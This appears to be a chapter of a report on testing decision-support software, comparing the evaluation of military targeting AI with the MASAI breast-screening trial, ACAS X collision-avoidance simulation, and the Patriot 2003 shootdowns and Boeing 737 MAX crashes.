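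Confirming the military software's flags would be much harder than confirming alerts in a hospital. A patient's diagnosis usually becomes known because staff keep examining the patient and recording the results, whether or not the software raised an alert. But it is possible that no one will ever visit a house the military software flagged. Testers would often have to rely on the analysts' later judgment. The hidden output could not have influenced the analysts, but they might have relied on the same misleading video or phone records as the software.

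Silent trials are therefore best suited to objects that a second sensor can confirm, such as ships, tanks and missile launchers. For houses, testers could store the software's predictions for a town that friendly troops expect to enter, then send inspectors to a random sample of flagged and unflagged buildings once it was safe. Khan and Gopal's survey in Nineveh shows that such visits are possible. Fighters might have moved out or removed the evidence before inspectors arrived, so inspectors would have to record some buildings as "unknown". If testers excluded these, they could overstate the software's accuracy, because the buildings that are hardest to classify afterwards may also be the ones the software gets wrong.

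## AI in breast cancer screening: a trial that waited for missed cancers

Breast cancer screening is the closest medical parallel to targeting, because its errors also surface late. When a radiologist misses a tumour on a mammogram (a breast X-ray), the woman gets an all-clear and nobody knows about the error. She may find a lump months later. A cancer found after a clear result and before the next screening round is called an interval cancer. Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could safely take over part of the radiologists' work. Its main measure was the rate of interval cancers, so the researchers had to wait two years after the last woman's screening.

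### How the trial worked

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues tested an alternative in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. A commercial program called Transpara gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7 percent of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots. Radiologists were supposed to read the images without these marks before displaying them.

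Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in southwest Sweden, and 172 opted out of the trial. After each mammogram, a computer randomly assigned the woman to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading without AI. The women did not know which group they were in, but the 16 radiologists did, so they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

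Random assignment makes two groups alike except for the AI and chance differences. The comparison of Somalia before and after Maven was not randomized, and the rules for strikes changed in the same year that the software arrived. Sweden also has cancer registries, which record a diagnosis whether or not screening had cleared the woman. The researchers could therefore learn what happened to the women nobody had acted on, whereas most records of air strikes leave out the comparable group.

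### Results in three stages

The researchers worried that a single reader would miss cancers, so they planned an early safety check after 80,000 women. Ordinary screening found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women. If AI-supported reading found 3 or fewer, they could stop the trial. They had a preliminary answer about a week after extracting the data, and published the safety analysis in 2023.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) then reported detection and workload for all the women. The interval cancer results came last, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

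| Measure (year published) | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, first 80,000 (2023) | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, full trial (2025) | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer (2025) | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists (2025) | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (2026) | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all known cancers that screening found (2026) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

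The main test was for non-inferiority, meaning that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The researchers weighed interval cancers against reading workload and set the margin at 20 percent more interval cancers. At the standard group's rate, that would be one additional interval cancer for about every 2,800 women.

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so AI-supported reading met the trial's limit. But the confidence interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, nevertheless introduces the decrease as significant. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference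 as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

AI-supported reading passed the test narrowly. The rates correspond to 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. If each group had had 88, the confidence interval would have run from about 0.74 to 1.34, and AI-supported reading would have failed despite doing exactly as well as double reading. Interval cancers are so rare that even 100,000 women were barely enough.

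### Why finding more cancers was not enough

By 2025 the researchers knew that screening had found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, while radiologists did 44 percent less reading and false alarms barely increased. Pathologists had confirmed the cancers from tissue samples, a far better reference standard than anything available for Lavender. The early results still could not show whether the method was safe, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms, and finding one (overdiagnosis) leads to needless treatment. The higher detection rate could mean that radiologists were catching dangerous tumours earlier or that they were finding more harmless ones.

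Earlier technologies had raised the same doubt. Lång and colleagues cite a study of an older kind of computer aid. After it was introduced, radiologists found 34 percent more in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, but no more invasive ones. The older aids also increased false alarms. Three-dimensional mammography finds more cancers too, but nobody has convincingly shown that it reduces interval cancers. Autier argued in *AI for reading screening mammograms* (2020) that trials should therefore judge AI mainly by interval cancers and by large or advanced tumours.

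In the safety analysis, 22 of the 41 additional cancers were in situ, which the researchers acknowledged could be a sign of overdiagnosis. The full results were more reassuring, as only 23 of the 76 additional cancers were in situ and none of those were low-grade. The AI group also had 16 cancers of the aggressive triple-negative type, compared with 6 in the other group. In the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel takes the mix of tumours as a sign of real benefit. However, 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, the grade that tends to grow most slowly.

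The interval cancers did not fully resolve this. Random assignment should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each group, but by the end doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the standard group. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than standard screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards, which leaves a difference of 65. Chance could account for some of these. Others may be tumours that the next screening round would have caught, and some may be harmless. If all 65 were harmless, excluding them would lower the share of cancers found by screening with AI from 80.5 to about 77 percent.

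The next screening round could help separate these explanations. If AI found tumours early, fewer should turn up in the AI group next time, provided radiologists read both groups' images the same way. Autier had asked for at least two rounds, and the published results cover one.

Targeting software that finds more targets poses a similar problem, even if every target is genuine. The extra targets could be commanders planning attacks or junior members who posed little threat, and the count of confirmed targets would be the same either way.

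### Objections and replies

The trial took place in one country, with one AI product, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, lists these limits in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), but considers its evidence stronger than that from earlier technical studies. American radiologists interviewed by Hall say that in US clinics one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so a comparison with double reading may not apply there.

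Lång and colleagues concede most of this. Fourteen of their 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and they accept that less experienced readers might do worse. They expect results to vary between AI products, but probably less than between radiologists. The trial did not record ethnicity, but Hernström and colleagues note that up to 35 percent of the people invited for screening have an immigrant background.

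Studies elsewhere help only in part. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that radiologists in Korea, each working alone, found 13.8 percent more cancers with AI support. In another trial, replacing one of two radiologists with AI did not reduce detection. The review advises against averaging these results with MASAI's because the trials were designed to answer different questions. The figures also measure only detection, so the doubt about harmless tumours remains. A much larger British trial, EDITH, has begun recruiting, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it is to include nearly 700,000 women over three years.

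Waiting also has a disadvantage, because the software can change before the results arrive. When MASAI's main result appeared in January 2026, almost five years after the first woman joined, there was already a newer version of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the two versions on past mammograms. The new version gave its top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 percent for the old version. For interval cancers, the figure was 44.5 percent, against 45.0 percent for the old version. A developer who checked only the cancers found by screening would have seen a clear improvement, but would not have learned that the software was no better on the cancers screening had missed. The MASAI researchers plan to store the trial's mammograms so that they can test later versions on them and compare the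 scores with the known outcomes.

### A military trial on archived cases

Stored cases would also let an armed force avoid most of the wait. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran AI on mammograms taken before 429 women were diagnosed with interval cancers. Two radiologists then judged whether the software had located each cancer. The test used the original screening images, and the women's diagnoses were already known by then.

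A military archive would hold the imagery, intercepts and database entries that staff had when they judged a building, along with a sealed answer based on later evidence. Some answers could come from thorough ground investigations of strikes. Others should come from towns that friendly troops later entered, since these would include buildings that nobody struck. The force would have to save the original material at the time, which the coalition failed to do with its drone footage of the Razzo house in Mosul.

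Running the software alone on such an archive would not be enough. In the trial, interval cancers fell by an estimated 12 percent and may not have fallen at all. One might have expected a large fall from past data, in which Transpara gave its top score to 45 percent of interval cancers. One likely reason for the difference is that screening confirmed cancer in only about 1 in 14 women with the top score, so radiologists had to dismiss most high scores and could dismiss a correct one. They had instructions to recall the 1 percent of women with the highest scores unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 39 percent of even this group.

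Analysts would therefore have to take part, and the testers would have to choose at random when they use the AI. Each analyst could judge half of the cases with the software and half without it, and nobody would see the same case twice. The testers would count both the civilian buildings that analysts approved as targets and the military ones they rejected, because an analyst who rejected everything would never approve a civilian building. The public figures for Maven and Lavender do not come from such a comparison.

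Suppose analysts without AI wrongly approve 20 percent of the civilian buildings in the archive, and the force will accept at most 25 percent with AI. If the software makes no difference, the testers would need about 1,000 judgments of civilian buildings in each group for an 80 percent chance of passing the test. Forty analysts judging 50 such buildings each could supply both groups. A result from only 50 buildings might not hold for others, so it would be better to use a larger archive and give different analysts different buildings. The test can be far smaller than MASAI because testers can fill an archive with difficult cases, whereas fewer than 2 in 1,000 women in MASAI had an interval cancer.

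Choosing difficult cases also distorts the result. Lång and colleagues designed their trial on the assumption that radiologists read an image differently when they know how common cancer is in the group it comes from. Analysts who notice that half of the buildings in a test are civilian will probably be more suspicious than with a real target list. Testers could reduce this effect by mixing the difficult cases into a longer list of ordinary ones and setting the time limits that analysts face in war. They would also have to leave out famous cases such as the Minab school, which analysts would recognise, and any case the developers had used for training.

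Passing a non-inferiority test only means the software is not much worse than current practice. If analysts without AI approve one civilian building in five, a system that matches them is still dangerous. The force would also need an absolute limit, like the minimum detection rate in MASAI's safety check.

### Random assignment in live operations

An archive study puts nobody at risk, and its main practical obstacles are secrecy and the work of finding out what the buildings were. Random assignment during a war is much harder to justify. Unlike people living near a proposed target, the women in MASAI could refuse to take part, and a radiologist read every mammogram in both groups. If nobody inspects the sites afterwards, the force would also be exposing residents to an experiment from which it could learn very little.

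Randomly choosing which units receive new software first is easier to defend, because armed forces rarely equip every unit at once and some have to wait anyway. A random order for Maven's expansion in 2018 would have created comparable groups with and without the software. The force would still need an outcome to compare, such as the share of wrong targets in a random sample of inspected strike sites. It could also begin with uses that do not lead directly to a strike, such as finding outdated entries on no-strike lists, where inspectors or local records could confirm many of the answers within weeks.

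## Aircraft collision avoidance: testing in millions of simulated encounters

Mid-air collisions between airliners are so rare that developers of collision warnings have almost none to count, whereas the MASAI researchers could wait two years and count the cancers that screening had missed. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate for jet transports at about one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours. All such aircraft together fly just over 75 million hours a year. To show with 95 percent confidence that a new system keeps the rate below that level, the whole fleet would have to fly with it for about 26 years without a collision.

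Developers therefore test the advice mainly in simulation, as they did for the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners have carried since the 1990s, and more thoroughly for its successor, ACAS X. Both are decision-support systems, but airlines train pilots to obey the strongest alerts immediately, so wrong advice is likely to lead to a wrong manoeuvre.

### From rules to a table of advice

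TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and works out their distance and altitude from the replies. If another aircraft comes too close, it first issues a traffic advisory, a spoken "Traffic, traffic" that prompts the crew to look outside. If a collision seems imminent, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb", "descend" or "level off". To choose the instruction, TCAS projects both flight paths in straight lines, assuming the pilot reacts after five seconds. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the mildest instruction that gives enough. Many other rules cover sensor errors and unusual cases, and the effects of changing any of them are hard to predict.

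ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of numbers. Its developers describe the method in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012). They set a high penalty for a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other, and much lower penalties for issuing an alert or reversing one. A computer then works backwards from the moment of a possible collision. For each combination of relative altitude, climb rates, time remaining and previous advice, it calculates the expected penalty of every available instruction.

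Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points and an alert carries a penalty of 10. In one situation, the chance of a near collision is 10 percent without an alert and 1 percent if the pilot climbs. The expected penalty is 100 points without an alert and 20 with a "climb" alert, so the system should issue the alert. In another situation, the chances are 0.5 and 0.1 percent. The expected penalty is then 5 points without an alert and 11 with one, so the system should not issue it. The real calculation covers as many as 10 million situations and took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer in 2012. In flight, the system checks the table once a second and allows for uncertainty about where the aircraft are.

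### Simulated encounters and the risk ratio

Developers need to test the table on encounters that resemble those in real airspace. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which helped develop both systems, built a statistical model from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. An early American model used 1,683 encounters from 12 radar sites, while Lincoln Laboratory's used 427,367 from 134 sites, according to Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008).

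The model gives the probability of each starting situation and of each change in speed, turn or climb during the encounter. It preserves relationships in the data, such as that aircraft tend to fly faster at higher altitudes. Developers can sample from it to generate millions of new encounters that are statistically similar to the ones radar recorded. They run each encounter with and without the warning system and compare the results.

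The main measure is the risk ratio, which Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, define as follows:

risk ratio = probability of a near collision with the system ÷ probability of a near collision without it

Suppose 2,000 of a million simulated encounters end in a near collision without the system. With it, 32 of those 2,000 still do, and another 28 encounters that would have ended safely now end in a near collision because of its advice. The risk ratio is (32 + 28) ÷ 2,000, or 3 percent. Developers need so many encounters because a sample of 1,000 would contain about two near collisions without the system and probably none with it. They can also generate dangerous encounters more often than they occur in real flight and correct for this by giving each one less weight.

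The risk ratio depends heavily on which aircraft carry the system and how their pilots respond. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) compared two versions of TCAS on 500,000 encounters and found ratios of 1.61 and 1.59 percent when both crews followed the advice.

| Simulated conditions | TCAS | ACAS X | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one aircraft has the system | about 12.5% | not given | Katz and colleagues |
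| Both have it and both crews respond | about 1.6% | not given | MIT Lincoln Laboratory |
| Early version of ACAS X | 8.96% | 4.80% | Kochenderfer and colleagues |
| ACAS X after 15 months of tuning | 3.60% | 1.48% | Holland and colleagues |

The TCAS figure fell from 8.96 to 3.60 percent between the last two comparisons, although those 15 months of tuning changed only ACAS X. Most of that fall must therefore come from different encounters or assumptions. The ratios are more useful for comparing two systems on identical encounters, as Holland and colleagues did, than for forecasting the risk in real flights. Even the measured difference between two systems can vary from study to study. Their prototype had a 59 percent lower risk than TCAS, but in later studies the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, estimated the improvement in safety at 20 percent.

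A system can have a good risk ratio and still give bad advice. Holland and colleagues tested nine versions of ACAS X, all of which had a lower risk ratio than TCAS. But the first version reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS, and in one encounter it switched between up and down ten times in 21 seconds. The developers found this in simulation, before any pilot had flown with the system, and prohibited repeated reversals.

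### Checking the simulator against real flights

Developers checked the simulations against several kinds of real data. They replayed more than 100,000 recorded encounters in which TCAS had issued alerts, mostly during normal, safe flying. In 2012 ACAS X issued 38 percent more alerts than TCAS on approaches to parallel runways, because the developers had left these approaches out of the model they used to calculate the table. The tests exposed this omission because they also used encounters from other sources.

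Next, pilots flew 279 scripted encounters at safe distances in two developmental flight tests. That is too few to measure a rare risk, but such tests can show whether aircraft, sensors and software behave as they do in the simulator. The team used the results to correct its simulation tools and fix several faults in ACAS X. Crews then flew with the system in unscripted traffic across the United States during a nine-month operational evaluation, which led to changes in the traffic advisories and the tracking software.

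Two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, publish the required performance and tests along with the code. Manufacturers build to this standard, and regulators approve the equipment and its installation in each type of aircraft. Both systems automatically broadcast a report of every resolution advisory, so monitoring continues in service. So far, the evidence from everyday use comes from TCAS. ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, had not entered regular service anywhere by January 2026.

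The method works because engineers know how aircraft move and can check their assumptions about pilots against recorded flights. The simulation also records the exact position of both aircraft, so developers can tell whether they nearly collided. Developers can run the same encounter with and without the advice, whereas an armed force cannot rerun events to find out what would have happened if it had not struck a house.

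Pilots are the least predictable part of an encounter. In 2002 two airliners collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of the TCAS instruction to climb. TCAS did not allow for this and did not reverse its advice to the other crew. ACAS X assigns probabilities to a range of response times, but its developers still have to estimate those probabilities. Assumptions about pilots' reactions also mattered in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

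### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents, blamed systemic failures by the FAA and the Army in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management (*Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026).

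The jet's TCAS gave its crew a traffic advisory, "Traffic, traffic", 19 seconds before the collision. It gave no instruction to climb or descend, known as a resolution advisory, because TCAS blocks these below 900 feet during descent. Under the airline's manual, pilots were not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. "TCAS worked as designed," Wagner (2026) writes in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, his presentation to the board. That design left crews without the system's strongest protection near the ground.

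Developers raised the altitude below which TCAS withholds advice after an early trial in airline service, because aircraft waiting on the ground were setting off alerts in those coming in to land. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes it possible to avoid many of these false alarms. But nobody adjusted the limit, as NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) notes, and ACAS Xa has the same one. Investigators asked five of the airline's pilots about the limit, and only one knew the altitude.

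An overall risk ratio can hide such a gap. Suppose 2 percent of near collisions would happen below the limit, and the system prevents all the others. Its risk ratio would be an excellent 2 percent, even though it would give no instructions in encounters below the limit.

After the accident, Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter at least 100 times for each of several set-ups, varying the sensor errors. With TCAS, lowering the limit to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 65 percent. ACAS Xa with the same 300-foot limit reduced the risk by more than 90 percent compared with the existing TCAS. These figures cover one accident and assume that pilots obey every instruction. Deciding whether to lower the limit everywhere would also require counting the extra false alarms. Still, engineers could have run similar simulations years earlier if someone had asked whether the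 old limit was still necessary.

### Certifying machine learning in aircraft

ACAS X is easier to certify than a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights set during training. A computer generated ACAS X's table, but engineers chose the penalties used to calculate it and can publish and inspect the result. Aviation's usual software standards rely on tracing code back to written requirements, and a neural network's weights do not correspond to individual requirements.

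A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, has worked on this problem since 2019. Its planned standard for machine learning in aeronautical systems is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE. The draft was open for comments in August and September 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). That August, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. A separate report on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, is due in June 2027.

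Regulators are also still developing their approach. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). In the United States, a NASA report sets out the evidence needed to certify machine-learned components, but it deals mainly with networks that stay fixed after training. Companies retrained Maven's models overnight for Ukraine, so evidence about one version might not have applied to the next. Armed forces therefore have no finished aviation standard for machine learning to adopt yet, but they can copy how developers tested ACAS X.

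### Why targeting is harder to simulate

In an aircraft encounter, both crews want to stay apart, whereas an armed group wants targeting software to fail and may change its habits once it learns what the software detects. A model fitted to nine months of the group's movements could be out of date in the tenth month. Aviation has to consider attackers too, and *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) does so, but the standard encounter models describe ordinary flying.

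Targeting also lacks a record from which to sample test cases. Radar tracks aircraft whether or not they come close to colliding, but an armed force rarely learns what was inside the buildings it did not strike. Aviation developers also lack data on new types of aircraft, and may have to rely on expert judgment instead. The test encounters in *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) include a set that developers designed for hovering aircraft. Developers can at least check some of those encounters by flying them.

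In a simulation, the correct answer for each building is known because a programmer decides whether it is a weapons store or a home. But the programmer must also decide what evidence each would produce, which can't be derived from physics. Suppose a simulated district has 100 weapons stores and 9,900 homes, and its designers assume that 80 percent of the stores and 5 percent of the homes receive deliveries at night. Software that flags night deliveries would produce 80 correct flags and 495 false ones, a precision of 14 percent. If 20 percent of real homes receive such deliveries, there would be 1,980 false flags and a precision of 4 percent. Simulating a million districts would make the 14 percent estimate more exact but would not correct it, because every district would use the same 5 percent assumption.

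### Finding gross faults cheaply

Simulation can still be useful when its error rates mean little. Ten reversals in 21 seconds were clearly unacceptable, whether or not the model of American airspace was accurate. Developers can also search for faults instead of waiting for random encounters to reveal them. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a program that looked for the most likely ways a near collision could occur with prototypes of ACAS X.

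Testers of targeting software could run a similar search on invented records. Even without knowing who is a militant, they can tell that a person's score should not depend on the order in which the software reads the files, or rise when someone adds proof that the person is a teacher. A search program could make thousands of small changes, such as a new phone number or a misspelled name, and report which ones raise an invented civilian's score above the threshold. It could do the same for buildings by changing dates, coordinates and image formats. Such a test might take a night of computing and a few days of review.

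Software that fails should go back to its developers. Passing would not show that the software is accurate, because the invented records might lack whatever misleads it in war. As with the changes to Maven after Minab, the test should include cases the developers have not seen.

Armed forces could copy aviation's monitoring without building a simulator. Targeting software could automatically report every recommendation, and the decision that followed, to an office outside the chain of command. The office could add these reports to its archive of past cases, but someone would still have to act on them. The NTSB found that before the Washington collision, the FAA and the Army had failed to share and analyse safety data that could have helped them identify the risk.

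## Patriot in 2003 and the Boeing 737 MAX: warnings from trials that were not acted on

US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. In both cases, trials had shown signs of the problem years earlier, but nobody fixed it.

Patriot can fire without a person's approval in one of its modes, and Boeing's software moved part of the aircraft's tail by itself, so neither is purely a decision-support system. But both depended on people to notice and stop the software's mistakes, and that human check is also the main safeguard against a wrong targeting recommendation.

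### How Patriot shot down a Tornado and an F/A-18

Patriot is a ground-based air defence system whose software tracks objects on radar and classifies them, for instance as aircraft or ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the launch, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The Army relied on automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which leave too little time for people to control each step.

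At 2:48 am local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Patriot software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The battery sent a coded radio query to the Tornado's identification equipment and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

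The British inquiry found several contributory factors. The software's criteria covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and a descending Tornado matched them. The aircraft's identification equipment had passed a check on the ground but probably lost power later without warning the crew. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification system that all coalition aircraft used, and the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Army had trained the operators to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little emphasis on recognising false alarms. If the operators had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

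Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby so that someone could check again before a missile was launched. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army engineering psychologist who has worked on air defence systems for more than 35 years, describes how this precaution failed. In April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile and detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

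An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. A short rehearsal might have exposed the confusion. Testers could have fed a false track into a simulator with the launchers on standby, then watched what happened when the officer ordered the launchers to ready.

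### What the exercises had shown

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that the encrypted identification system had "performed very poorly" in the war. It noted that many training exercises had revealed the same weakness. The panel was puzzled that the problem "never garners enough resolve and support to result in a robust fix".

One possible reason is that faulty identification could occur many times in an exercise without causing a shootdown. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the war, and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. At that rate, an exercise with 500 flights would have had only a 2 percent chance of producing a shootdown. Missing or wrong identification replies were far more common. Testers have to treat these common failures as the warning, because the accident will usually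 not happen until the war.

Even a rare error mattered a great deal because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. Patriot engaged nine real ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so about 18 percent of its engagements were mistakes. The Defense Science Board judged its largely automatic way of operating, which suited heavy missile attacks, a poor match for a sky with so few missiles and so many friendly aircraft.

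Better identification equipment might have saved the Tornado's crew but not necessarily White. In Hawley's account, the battery fired at a missile that did not exist. The panel's public summary says instead that the aircraft itself was misclassified, and cautions that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. The full report is classified.

Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992. There had been reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, but he writes that the Army's pride in Patriot's performance turned into complacency. His conversations with developers and trainers had no effect, so he wrote a paper on how people fail when they supervise automation. After the shootdowns, a member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". This is Hawley's own account of being proved right,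 and he concedes that specialists like him can predict the kinds of error but not when or how often they will occur. But he also reports that operational tests between the two wars produced some of the same kinds of incident. Such incidents still occur in tests of newer software when events do not follow the test script, even though the Army has since changed its training and added more oversight of launches.

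A mistaken assumption about operators had already contributed to a Patriot failure in 1991, when the system did not intercept an Iraqi missile that hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains that a timing error in the software grew the longer the computer ran. Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

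### How the 737 MAX relied on its pilots

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which lowered the nose when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on any flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down. If the pilots corrected this with their trim switches, MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds later.

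This happened on both flights that crashed. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, one sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other, and MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the difference was about 59 degrees.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It assumed that pilots would treat this like a runaway stabiliser, a known fault in which a motor keeps moving the horizontal surface on the tail. Pilots learn to stop the motor with two cutout switches, and the FAA assumes in its guidance that they will do so within four seconds. Partly on this basis, Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". That rating did not require a second sensor, so Boeing's untested assumption about pilots affected the aircraft's design. Boeing's military tanker has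 a version of MCAS that uses two sensors.

Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator but left out much of what would confuse them in flight. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how engineers made the stabiliser move without simulating the failed sensor that could cause the movement. In real flight, the bad sensor also made the captain's control column shake, as it does before a stall, and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. Unlike the test pilots, who had one fault to recognise, the airline crews had to work out which of several alarms mattered most.

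Crews on three flights experienced the fault, and none reacted as Boeing had assumed. The third was the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before its crash, and it landed safely. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cutout switches. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not learn of it.

### The test pilot who took more than ten seconds

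Before the 737 MAX first flew, Boeing had evidence against its assumption about how quickly pilots would react. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites internal emails about simulator tests in 2012. One Boeing pilot, with help from a colleague, reacted to a runaway stabiliser in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic". An engineer then asked whether Boeing should adopt that rating on the assumption that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough".

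Two pilots are far too few to estimate how many others would be slow. But if only 1 pilot in 1,000 reacted that slowly, the chance of finding one in a test of two would be 0.2 percent, so the result was a good reason to test more people. Boeing would have had to test about 300 pilots, with none reacting too slowly, to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 would.

The simulated fault occurred during a tightening turn, which is harder to handle than ordinary flight. Boeing's chief engineer for the 737 MAX, Michael Teal, told the committee that he had always known a runaway stabiliser could be catastrophic if pilots did not intervene. The committee replied that this missed the point, because a trained test pilot had tried to intervene and failed. Teal learned of that result only while preparing for his 2020 interview.

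Six internal Boeing documents between 2015 and 2018 mentioned the slow reaction. At least four Boeing employees with authority to act on the FAA's behalf prepared, approved or received them. Boeing found no record that anyone had shared them with the agency, and the rules did not require Boeing to do so.

Other warnings got the same response. In 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016, after a test pilot noticed MCAS working against his inputs, engineers discussed what a faulty sensor might do. They decided not to redesign the software, and Boeing later said its experts had expected crews to cope using familiar techniques.

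The FAA relied on the same safeguard after the Lion Air crash. It ordered new instructions telling pilots to use the cutout switches and allowed the aircraft to keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and appear to have used them. But the aircraft was already so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. The data suggest that they later turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

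### Why nobody stopped either system

| | Patriot | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator had to do | Spot a wrong classification in about a minute | Recognise the fault and stop it in about four seconds |
| Contrary evidence | Identification failures in exercises, similar incidents in operational tests | A test pilot who took more than ten seconds |
| Response before the accidents | No lasting correction | No redesign, and no record of telling the FAA |

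Many people knew about Patriot's identification problem, but none of them was clearly responsible for fixing it. The Army operated the batteries, an Air Force-led headquarters controlled the airspace, and the identification equipment was in aircraft from several services and countries. An Army tester could report that a British Tornado had not replied to an identification signal, but could not order the aircraft's repair.

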